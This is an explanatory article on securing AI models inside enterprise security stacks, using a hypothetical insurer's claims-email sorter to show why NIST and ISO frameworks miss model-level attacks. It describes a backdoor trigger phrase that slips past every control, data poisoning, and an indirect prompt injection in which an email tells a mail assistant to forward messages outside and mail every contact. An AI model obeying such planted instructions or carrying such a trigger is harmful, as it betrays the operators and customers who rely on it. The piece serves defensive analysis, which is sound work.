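# AI model security in enterprise security architecture: validation, audit and provenance

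## AI models as assets in an enterprise security stack

Enterprise security architecture is the plan by which an organisation protects its computers, networks and data. In practice it is a security stack, made up of layers of tools and procedures, from network and identity controls to monitoring, so that an intruder who gets past one layer still faces the next. Many companies now run AI models inside that stack. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. This matters for security because an attacker can corrupt a model, manipulate it or make it leak information while the file, the account and the machine around it all appear normal. This danger is usually called model-level risk, and published security frameworks mostly leave it out and cover the systems around the model instead.

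### What a model is

Training a model starts with data, such as a hundred thousand emails that clerks have already sorted. The training software first sets the model's numbers, called weights, to arbitrary values. It then repeatedly compares the model's answers with the clerks' and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished model is one or more files of numbers. Inference means running the model on new input, such as a newly arrived email.

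For a language model, which produces text, the mathematics is compact. Call the input x and the output y, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, and let θ stand for all the weights. The model gives the output a probability one token at a time:

P(y | x; θ) = P(y₁ | x; θ) × P(y₂ | y₁, x; θ) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1), x; θ)

Training looks for the weights, θ, that make the recorded outputs as probable as possible. Everything the model does, wanted or unwanted, depends on these weights, and a large model has billions of them. A reviewer cannot look for a line of code such as "if the email contains this phrase, treat it as genuine", because none exists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they often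 can open-source software.

Few companies train a language model from scratch. A developer pre-trains a general model on a very large body of text, much of it scraped from the internet. Others then adapt it by fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on their own examples. Anything the first developer put into the weights, knowingly or not, can remain in the adapted model.

### Two ways to get one

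A company can download open weights, which are model files that the developer has published for anyone to run and modify, or it can send text over the internet to a vendor's interface (an API) and receive the model's answers. A company that downloads the weights can test the model for as long as it likes and check that the file has not changed, but an attacker can download an identical copy to practise on. If the company uses the API, the weights stay with the vendor and the company can examine only the answers.

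Insurers both buy finished generative AI products and build on pre-trained models. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by the EU's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of them already use generative AI (models that produce content such as text), though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA found that they rely heavily on outside providers, whether they buy or build. According to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, a digest by the law firm DLA Piper, insurers buy for general productivity and build on third-party or open-source models where they want a competitive edge. *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, by the law firm RPC, reports that 64% of the uses are in the back office, where customers don't see them.

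An insurer of this kind might download an open-weight language model, fine-tune it on several years of its own claims emails and run it on its own servers to sort incoming mail by type, urgency and whether a claim needs a fraud check. It might call a vendor's model for other jobs, such as summarising a long file for an adjuster.

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that closely resembles the sorter. It uses a downloaded model with eight billion weights, fine-tuned on millions of past warranty claims. Given a customer's complaint and its cause, the model drafts the corrective action, and in about 80% of the evaluated cases the draft nearly matched the action on record. The model ran on the company's premises to keep claim data inside. The name of the original model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reflects its supply chain. The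 Chinese developer DeepSeek had built it on Meta's Llama model, so two other companies had shaped the weights before they were trained on any claims data.

Accuracy does not settle the choice between local and hosted models. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) compared the two at sorting a personal multilingual inbox. The best hosted model identified the type of email correctly 74.0% of the time and the best local one 68.8%, with overlapping error margins. A far simpler classifier that uses weighted word counts beat both, at 78.8%.

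### The layers around the model

Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. Gateways at the edge check where traffic is going, and some scan its contents. The insurer's gateway treats a call to the vendor's model like any other connection to an approved address.

Identity and access controls determine which resources each person or program may access. A model server has an account like any other program. In a draft outline on securing predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), NIST (2026) asks organisations to authorise only the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". Endpoint protection is software on laptops and servers that checks for known malicious files and unusual behaviour, such as a process that suddenly starts encrypting the disk.

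Programs usually reach those servers through a build pipeline, an automated sequence that fetches components, tests them and packages the result. A good pipeline also checks for known vulnerabilities and verifies hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice changing even one bit of the file changes the hash.

All these layers produce records, which central logging gathers in one place. Analysts in a security operations centre search them for patterns that no single record would show, such as a login from a new country followed by a large download. Once or twice a year, compliance auditors compare evidence of all this with a framework's list of requirements, such as keeping an inventory, reviewing who has access and retaining logs.

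The existing security layers also protect a model. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the security of AI systems as closely intertwined with that of the infrastructure they run on, which is surely right. Anyone trying to copy the insurer's fine-tuned weights or swap the file for another has to get through the same layers as any other intruder. But these layers collect evidence about files, accounts, connections and processes, and none of them checks whether the model sorted an email correctly.

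### Attacks on the model itself

Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the hosting platform to older cybersecurity catalogues. Six of the attacks it covers matter most for a company like the insurer.

Evasion means altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. One commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages that harvest passwords) classified web pages partly by their appearance. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

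A poisoning attack corrupts a model's training data or weights. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter had learned, so that later malicious mail would get through. The filter was vulnerable because it kept learning from the mail it received. An insurer that retrains its sorter every month on recent claims emails is vulnerable in the same way, because anyone who can file a claim can add to the training data.

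A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The resulting classifier put any picture with the patch into that class. The attacker must be able to influence the training and to send the trigger to the trained model. Sending the trigger to a claims mailbox is easy because the address is public.

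In model extraction, an attacker submits many inputs to a model, records the outputs, and uses them to work out the model's details or to train a substitute that performs about as well. The substitute is often a step toward another goal. For example, researchers who wanted to get past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint first trained a shadow model, then used what they learned from it against the real system.

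Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. One of the most widely used methods is a simple threshold test. Training lowers the model's error, or loss, on the examples it learns from, so the attacker computes the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold, typically the average loss on training examples. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was in it is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

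Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the model follows text in its input as if it were an instruction from its operator. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The attacker may be the user or, in the indirect form, a third party who plants the text in something the model will read later. For example, an email can contain an instruction for the assistant built into a mail program to forward certain messages to an outside address. Researchers have described versions that also include an instruction to send the same email to everyone in the contact list.

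| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs | What the attacker damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Control of an input | Correctness of answers |
| Poisoning | In training | Control of some training data, or of the weights | Correctness, or usefulness of the whole model |
| Backdoor | In training, then in use | A hand in training, and a way to deliver the trigger | Correctness on chosen inputs |
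| Model extraction | In use | Permission to send queries | Secrecy of the model |
| Membership inference | In use | Permission to send queries | Privacy of the training data |
| Prompt injection | In use | Access to the prompt, or to something the model reads | Correctness, privacy or availability |

How much the attacker knows about the model also matters. Someone with the weights can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage, while an outsider has to use trial and error. But Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and that some hostile prompts developed on open-weight models also work against closed ones. The insurer therefore cannot rely on its vendor's secrecy for protection.

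### A backdoor that passes every layer

Suppose an attacker takes a popular open model, trains it to treat any claim containing the phrase "as agreed with your regional office" as routine, and publishes the result under a plausible name. An engineer at the insurer downloads it. The gateway records a connection to a well-known model repository, which the rules allow. The build pipeline finds that the file's hash matches the published one, because the attacker published the tampered file itself. Endpoint protection finds no malicious code, since the file holds only numbers. Fine-tuning on honest emails may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later users' fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training. The sorter scores as well as a clean model would on the insurer's test emails, because none of them contains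 the phrase. Once in service, it runs under its own account and opens only its assigned mailbox, so the security operations centre has nothing to investigate. The compliance auditor finds the model in the inventory, with a named owner and a recent access review. When a fraudster then sends a claim containing the phrase, the sorter treats it as routine and the log shows nothing unusual.

Cruder poisoning that degrades the model across the board would probably have shown up in the accuracy figures. What the fraudster gains from the backdoor depends on how the insurer uses the label. The fraudster gets money if the label releases a payment, but only faster handling if a clerk still reads every routine claim.

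### Validation, audit and provenance

Three kinds of check could apply to a case like this, and people often confuse them. Model validation tests whether the model does its job and keeps doing it under attack. The insurer's testers send the sorter disguised, misleading and hostile emails and count the failures. A model audit establishes whether someone other than the builder can confirm, from evidence, that the model met the stated requirements. Provenance is the record of where the model and its data came from and who changed them.

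Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. Signed records could prove that the sorter was derived from a particular published file, but that file could still contain a backdoor. A model of unknown origin might withstand every attack tried on it. The insurer is in a worse position on all of these questions with the vendor's model. It can test the model by sending queries, but it has only the vendor's word for the model's origin and cannot be sure that the model answering today is the one it tested in the spring.

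There are broadly three views on how companies should secure AI models. The first is that AI is software, so companies should extend the controls they already have. The second is that models need a validation and audit function independent of the teams that build and run them. The third is that nobody can verify a model well enough, so companies should limit what it can reach. Vassilev and colleagues lean towards this view when they advise designers to treat models as untrusted components. Much of the disagreement is about facts. It concerns whether real attackers manipulate models or just hide ordinary malware in model files, and whether anyone can prove where a model came from or find a backdoor by inspecting it. It also concerns whether tests predict how a model behaves under attack, and whether an auditor can establish afterwards which model ran and what it did.

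## Why security frameworks left model behaviour out

Most companies base their security on a framework, a published catalogue of outcomes or controls against which auditors and customers can assess them. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is probably the best known. Version 2.0 (CSF 2.0), published in February 2024, lists outcomes under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. NIST's SP 800-53, which US federal agencies have to use, is far more detailed, with over a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families such as access control and incident response. ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for which many companies seek certification, sets requirements for running a security programme and lists 93 reference controls in an annex.

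An AI model falls within the scope of all three. The insurer's email sorter is software, its weights are data and its server is a system component. But the controls mostly cover who owns the model, who can reach it, whether anyone has altered it and whether the company can restore it after a failure. They barely cover how the model responds to a hostile email.

### NIST's own statement

NIST acknowledged this in January 2023 in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. According to Appendix B, which compares the risks of AI with those of traditional software, earlier guidance could not "comprehensively address" security concerns about evasion, model extraction, membership inference, attacks on availability and other machine learning attacks. That guidance also could not account for the risks of third-party AI and of models, such as the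 insurer's sorter, that are trained outside an organisation's security controls or trained for one field and then fine-tuned for another.

The appendix also gives some reasons for the gap. Standards for testing AI are underdeveloped, it is hard to decide what to test, and changes during training can fundamentally alter how a system performs. NIST still recommends the older frameworks for general security and privacy, so its criticism is that they are incomplete.

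The admission is more credible because NIST wrote two of the three frameworks above, but NIST does not support it with a control-by-control comparison. It also covers only guidance from before January 2023, and CSF 2.0 came out 13 months later. Confirming the gap therefore requires checking the controls themselves.

### Five ordinary controls and a poisoned model

Take the insurer's backdoored sorter again, correctly stored and accessed. SP 800-53 has a control for each of five common safeguards.

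An inventory (control CM-8) would not catch the backdoor, but it would help if someone later announced that a particular download was poisoned. The insurer could then check whether it was running that model, provided the inventory entry named the original model as well as "claims sorter, version 3".

File integrity checking (SI-7) would detect if someone swapped the file after approval. But this file already had the backdoor when it arrived, so the control protects the poisoned version from alteration.

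Access control (AC-6, least privilege) doesn't catch the fraud either, because the fraudster never logs in to anything. It does limit the damage, since an account that can only label emails can't release a payment.

Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) compares installed software with a list of known flaws. A scanner might well find an outdated library on the model server, but it would miss an unreported backdoor in the model's weights because the list has no entry for it.

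Penetration testing (CA-8), in which testers attack the system with permission, is the only one of the five controls that could find the backdoor, since testers can send the sorter any email they like. But they would have to think of the trigger phrase. Even a vocabulary of only 10,000 common words allows 10²⁴ six-word phrases, and trying them all at a million test emails a second would take about 30 billion years. That overstates the difficulty, since most of these phrases are gibberish and part of the trigger phrase might be enough to set off the backdoor. Guessing is still hopeless, so the testers would need a way to work back from the model to its trigger.

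### Studies that measure the gap

Three studies quantify the gap, but their results depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. None of them involved attacking a model at a company that complied with a framework, which would be the most direct test.

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) rated how well five frameworks cover ten causes of AI-related security failure in government bodies, which were drawn from the literature. "Full" meant explicit operational controls or accountability structures, "partial" meant general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" meant no relevant provision. Of the 50 ratings, 6 were full, 23 partial and 21 none.

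| Framework | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CSF 2.0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| COBIT 2019 (IT governance) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| NIST AI RMF | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI management) | 1 | 5 | 4 |

These figures cover little of the risk at the model level. The ten causes include staff using AI tools without approval, overloaded security teams and weak procurement rules, but not poisoning or evasion. The closest is supply chain exposure, which for Salahuddin and colleagues mainly means a breach at a cloud vendor. They give ISO/IEC 27001 full marks for it, but also write that the standard's supplier controls suit buying software and leave gaps when a company calls a live model through an API.

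The authors assigned the ratings without a formal coding process, and at least one is doubtful. They give the AI RMF full marks on opaque decisions because of its "Explain function", but the AI RMF's only four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Their observation that CSF 2.0 defines no AI-specific controls is more useful here than the totals, because Appendix B was too early to include CSF 2.0.

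*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined three pieces of AI-specific guidance: the AI RMF, the EU's ALTAI checklist for trustworthy AI, and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's privacy regulator. Five researchers read all three line by line and logged every recommendation that could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written. They counted 136 concerns, 78 of them in the AI RMF, and rated each for probability and severity. They agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.84 to 0.90.

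The study's main result is that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed. But that figure is the share of the researchers' own concerns about the document that rank as high or extremely high risk, not a share of the risks a company faces. The paper's discussion gives 56.41% instead, and its breakdown by risk level gives 63% (49 of 78), perhaps because the cut-offs differ. Four industry experts checked only a subset of the concerns. Many concerns are about vague wording, such as the undefined phrase "acceptable limits". The study is decent evidence that AI guidance is too vague to serve as a security standard, which nobody designed it to be, but I would not rely on the percentages.

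For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) held one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, six of them in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity. Eleven of the 15, including five of those six, described a lack of AI-specific standards. Eight described a lack of tools for assessing AI, and ten said they had to take third parties' compliance on blind faith. The researchers recruited through their own networks, interviewed no machine learning engineers and grouped the answers into themes themselves. They asked about trustworthy AI in general, so someone who wanted a standard for fairness would count towards the eleven. The interviews show that practitioners notice the lack of standards, but not how many would use one to test for attacks.

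### What companies do

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer of machine learning models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction puts the number without the right tools at 25 of 28.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst explained: "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box."

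The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% included 40% that reviewed the tools periodically and 24% that assessed them once. The survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

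The two results are hard to compare, because the World Economic Forum asked only whether a process exists. A questionnaire about where a vendor stores customer data would count, even if nobody tested the model with hostile inputs. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate Cisco survey in which only 29% of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a reason to publicise a low number. Still, far more companies probably now review AI tools than test how models behave under attack.

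### Controls protect assets

The most basic explanation for the gap is that security controls protect assets, while checking that outputs are correct is someone else's job. Security specialists traditionally aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability, where integrity means that nobody has altered an asset without permission. The insurer itself approved the poisoned sorter, so the file meets this definition of integrity.

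This division of labour made sense for ordinary software. If a program calculated a premium wrongly, that was a bug, and the developers' tests were supposed to find it. An attacker who wanted to change the result usually had to break into something first, and controls could catch the break-in, but an attacker can change a model's output by sending an email that the model reads.

SP 800-53 includes a control on outputs (SI-15), which requires a check that a program's output matches the expected content. It suits cases such as a web form that returns a whole customer database. The backdoored sorter passes the check because it returns "routine", one of the labels it is supposed to return. This explanation fits the five-control test better than the other proposed causes, and it applies to evasion as much as to backdoors.

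### CVE identifiers and models

Another explanation is that companies rely on a shared numbering system, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), to fix flaws. Someone reports a flaw, an authorised organisation gives it a number, the record lists the affected versions, and the vendor releases a patch. Scanners then look for the affected versions. At a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program, one speaker described CVE as a solution to a naming problem, and a naming system works best for things with clear boundaries.

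Almost any classifier can be evaded with some altered input, so there is no list of affected versions and no safe version to upgrade to. Retraining is the closest thing to a patch, but it changes the weights that every other answer depends on. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew how to confirm that a "patched" model would perform as well as the old one without sharing its weaknesses.

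NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and argues against assigning CVEs to models. CVEs track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", whereas extraction, membership inference and evasion exploit properties of machine learning in general. Giving each model its own CVE would only repeat that models are susceptible to known attacks. NVIDIA says the flaw is in the application around the model, and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing the commands on.

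Some cases fit this account well. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the exact version ranges affected by a prompt-injection flaw in the software development platform GitLab, such as from 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2. A company can check its version against the list and upgrade.

But the comparison with SQL injection understates the model's part in the flaw. A developer can prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data. According to CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, a language model often has no way to tell which text in its prompt is malicious. The application can restrict what the model does but can't remove this weakness. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of a public list of flaws.

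Backdoors fit the CVE system better because a backdoored file is a discrete object with a hash, and a company can replace it with a clean copy. NVIDIA accepts that deliberately poisoned weights may deserve a CVE. The poor fit of other attacks helps explain why vulnerability management neglected evasion, extraction and membership inference, but it is a weak excuse for neglecting backdoors. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, a working group formed in August 2024 to develop guidance on which AI problems should qualify for a CVE.

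### Nothing to audit against

An auditor needs a requirement they can check with a yes or no, such as "the company removes a leaver's access within 24 hours". But companies train models because nobody can write down the rule for the task. If the insurer could specify which emails need a fraud check, it could write an ordinary program to sort them.

Partial specifications are possible. The insurer can set a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of emails. Researchers also use a robustness condition, which says that small changes to an input x must not change the model's answer f(x):

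f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is the largest change the model must tolerate. For images, d can be the change in pixel values. Emails have no good equivalent, since inserting "not" can reverse the meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A model could also meet the condition around every test email and still contain a backdoor, if adding the trigger phrase counts as a change larger than ε.

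Some specifications do exist, but they cover only part of what the insurer cares about. The newer AI standards have not filled the gap. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess AI risks but leaves the method to them, as Huwyler (2025) notes in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. An auditor can confirm that the insurer carried out an assessment without learning whether the sorter withstands an attack.

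### Divided duties

Data scientists build models and security staff protect systems, and each group can easily assume that the other is dealing with attacks on models. Many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed believed that popular machine learning toolkits were already secure against manipulation. One organisation that used a hosted service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Ten of the 15 professionals in McCormack and colleagues' study described departments that worked in isolation from one another.

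Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed professionals about their concern over attacks on models. Both measures of a security background were significantly associated with concern (p = 0.017 and 0.035), while neither measure of a machine learning background was (p = 0.101 and 0.056). The survey had only 12 respondents, so one or two different answers could move a result across the usual threshold of 0.05. If the pattern is real, it would fit the theory, since the people who build models would be the less worried group.

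The 2020 interviews provide a rough test of this cause. In some organisations, depending on their size, the developer and the security person were on the same team or were the same person. If divided duties were the main problem, small companies should have done better. Only three of the 28 organisations said they secured their models, and the three that gave no usable answer were government bodies, so at least seven of the ten small or medium-sized businesses must have said no. Small companies also have less money and expertise, which makes the comparison less reliable, but merging the two jobs was evidently not enough.

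### Few incidents and slow revisions

Security teams prioritise attacks they have seen. Huwyler classified 133 publicly reported AI incidents from May to November 2025 and put 61% under misuse, 27% under unreliable outputs and 5% under supply chain. The other six categories, which include poisoning and evasion, had nine incidents between them. This is one author's classification, and it counts prompt injection as misuse, so nine is probably too low a count for attacks on models.

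A publicised incident can shift attention. When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, more than chose any other. The researchers thought the reason might be Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. But low incident counts are partly a result of the gap itself, because a company that never checks its model's behaviour will record a successful backdoor attack as an ordinary mistake, if it notices at all.

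The last explanation is that standards move slowly. Salahuddin and colleagues call the problem "speed asymmetry", because an employee can adopt an AI tool in minutes, while a governance document takes months or years to write. This is true of the recent spread of generative AI, but it doesn't explain the neglect of older attacks. The committees had several chances to add controls on model behaviour to the main frameworks after researchers demonstrated backdoors in 2017. NIST published the current revision of SP 800-53 in 2020, ISO revised 27001 in 2022, and CSF 2.0 appeared a year after NIST described the gap in its own appendix.

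Standards bodies have mostly put AI into separate documents. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 both date from 2023. That year, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also examined how far existing standards could cover AI. NIST has since begun work on an AI profile for the CSF and on overlays that adapt SP 800-53. A company that wants only an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't have to consult any of these documents.

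## The view that AI is software and existing controls can be extended

Companies that follow SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001 already have tools for applying the controls, and staff and auditors who know them. Supporters of extending these controls want companies to adapt them to AI, and to write new ones only where the old ones can be shown to fail. The best-known statements of this view come from people who work on government security policy, none of whom denies that models have weaknesses of their own.

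### The case for extension

In 2021 Congress told NIST to write a voluntary risk framework for AI, which became the AI RMF. Andrew Grotto, a Stanford researcher, had helped develop the original Cybersecurity Framework under President Obama. He and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci, urged NIST to start from a "rebuttable presumption" that the risks of AI extend those of older technology. In law, a court treats a rebuttable presumption as true until someone proves otherwise, so the burden of proof would fall on anyone who wanted a separate framework for AI.

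According to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Grotto's main reason for extending existing controls was that AI will run alongside and inside existing systems, so it makes little sense to manage its risks separately. He also argued that many of the risks are old, though his example, bias in credit scoring, is a weak one for security purposes. He and his colleagues accepted that a model's weakness can lie in how it learns, where the usual cycle of cataloguing flaws and issuing patches doesn't help. They wanted NIST to begin by finding where its frameworks fell short, so their presumption in favor of existing controls can fail for evasion, for example, and still hold for stolen passwords.

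In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2023, Lai and Spring put it more bluntly: "AI is a type of software system." They wanted AI developers to apply ordinary security practice to design, testing, incident management and retirement, and complained that many had avoided this. They also wanted CVE-style identifiers for AI flaws, but NVIDIA opposes assigning them to models.

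The most practical argument for this view is that an attacker who wants to change a model's output doesn't have to craft a deceptive input. They can break into the server instead, which attackers already know how to do. Weaknesses specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. This is good advice for an insurer that hasn't patched its model server, but it is less useful against the fraudster with the trigger phrase, who never needs to break in, or to a company whose basic security is already sound.

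Extending existing controls can also address some attacks that sound new. Because attackers can extract training data from a model, Lai and Spring suggest restricting access to the model as tightly as access to that data. The insurer already has rules about who may read claims files, and it can apply them to the sorter. Lai and Spring are less confident about evasion. They call inputs that force a misclassification "practically different" from the bad inputs programmers usually guard against, even if the idea is similar.

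ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) reviewed existing standards and concluded that general ones such as ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 (quality management) can reduce many of AI's risks if someone explains how to apply them. It gives data poisoning as an example. Quality standards already cover data manipulation but don't mention poisoning, so without a page of guidance a company may not realise that the same measures help against both.

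They also found gaps that guidance alone would not fill:

- Companies comply with these two standards as organisations, while the right safeguards depend on the particular system.
- Existing standards don't fully cover tracing data and AI components from their origin through every later change.
- Methods for measuring a model's robustness are still a research topic, and researchers' results are often not comparable.
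- If a model keeps learning in use, its operator can hardly check the quality of the new data in real time.

This was an expert review and did not test whether a compliant company resists attack. It is fairly good evidence for extending existing controls to data handling and infrastructure, but much weaker evidence for extending them to the model's behaviour.

### AI in the Cybersecurity Framework

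NIST has largely adopted this view. It describes the SP 800-53 controls as a foundation for managing AI risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software", and has two projects under way on that basis.

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It gives each of the framework's 106 detailed outcomes a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Where the drafters found nothing special about AI, they wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning the company's existing programme is enough. They describe the ranking as subjective.

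These four entries bear on a company that buys or downloads a model:

| CSF outcome | Priority for securing AI | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-01: supply chain programme | 2 | "data provenance should be weighted just as heavily as software and hardware origin" |
| GV.SC-05: supplier contracts | 2 | AI has a larger supply chain, but "the method remains the same as any other type of software" |
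| GV.SC-06: checks before choosing a supplier | 2 | Consider the supplier's trustworthiness, data transparency, and training and evaluation methods |
| GV.OC-05: services the company depends on | 1 | "Users need to understand how AI makes decisions" and how to recognise its mistakes |

Four of the seven supply chain entries from GV.SC-01 to GV.SC-07 use the phrase about standard practices in the column on securing AI. This is a strong form of the extension view, and it is probably right for some attacks. The check in GV.SC-06 might well have stopped the insurer's poisoned download, because an engineer who looked into the publisher would have found an unknown account with a plausible name. The check would have done little if the attacker had poisoned a well-known developer's training data.

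The same entry, GV.SC-06, recommends adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attacks on the model, before a company adopts a third-party AI tool, but only in the column on using AI for defence. An insurer that followed the entry exactly would test a phishing filter this way before buying it, but would check only the supplier of its claims sorter. This difference may be a drafting error, and Megas and colleagues warn that the text could change significantly.

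### Tailoring a control

NIST's other project adapts SP 800-53 through control overlays. To make an overlay, NIST selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them where AI poses unique risks, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan. Organisations don't have to use the overlays. NIST plans one volume on method and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents (systems that take actions with limited supervision).

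The drafters start from the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and match them to controls. They assume the organisation already has the SP 800-53 moderate-impact baseline, then tailor the controls to a use case. One use case in the January 2026 outline on predictive AI is a model that screens job applicants' CVs, which closely resembles the claims sorter because strangers supply the input and the company updates the model from later results.

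Software integrity (SI-07) is the easiest control to extend, though the outline only names it as a candidate. Weights are stored in ordinary files, so the insurer would add them to the files it already monitors, along with the configuration that shapes the model's answers. At approval it would record the files' hashes where the model server can't overwrite them. The server would recompute the hashes each time it loaded the sorter and refuse to start if one had changed.

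NIST did work out the entry for vulnerability scanning (RA-05). The catalogue lets each organisation choose when to scan, and the outline specifies "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals that depend on risk. NIST also tells organisations to consider machine learning libraries and model files, which ordinary scans may miss. The insurer might therefore scan after each monthly retraining, which would find outdated libraries sooner but still not the backdoor.

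Impact analysis (CM-04), the review a company carries out before changing a system, extends further. NIST notes that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the review should cover behaviour too. Before upgrading a library, the insurer could run the same thousand emails through the model with the old and new versions and compare the labels. Any competent team could run this test of the model's behaviour.

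The quality metrics in SA-15(01) can include resilience against known types of attack, and NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their own targets. An insurer could, for example, require the sorter to misclassify at most 5% of 500 disguised emails. An auditor could check that figure, but the insurer could choose an easy test because NIST sets no minimum.

The outline covers 11 controls or enhancements and does not change the wording of any requirement. It adds discussion to all 11 and fills in a value for one, vulnerability scanning. Organisations have to meet the requirements in SP 800-53, but the discussion only explains the controls. An auditor who checked only the requirements would therefore be using almost the same text as before. However, NIST calls these entries illustrative and asked reviewers whether the overlays need controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

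MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had already made its own mapping because NIST had not published one. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) starts from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and matches its threats to SP 800-53 controls for each of four parts of a system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. The same control can need different guidance for the model than for the server. *SAFE-AI* also provides interview questions and answers for assessors, so that existing teams can keep their usual process. The proposal is close to a pure extension of existing practice, leaving four of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process largely unchanged.

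### Two unfinished drafts and a new name

Neither NIST project has produced a final document. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the date to between April and June 2026, with the whole series due in 2027. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the outline as the latest draft when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026.

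The profile is a little further along, since it has a full preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Participants at a January workshop had raised the need for consistent AI terms and asked how stable the profile would be over time, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. Stability is a problem for a document that takes years to finish. A company planning its controls for 2027 can borrow ideas from both drafts, but it can't yet require compliance with them in a contract and expect the text to stay the same.

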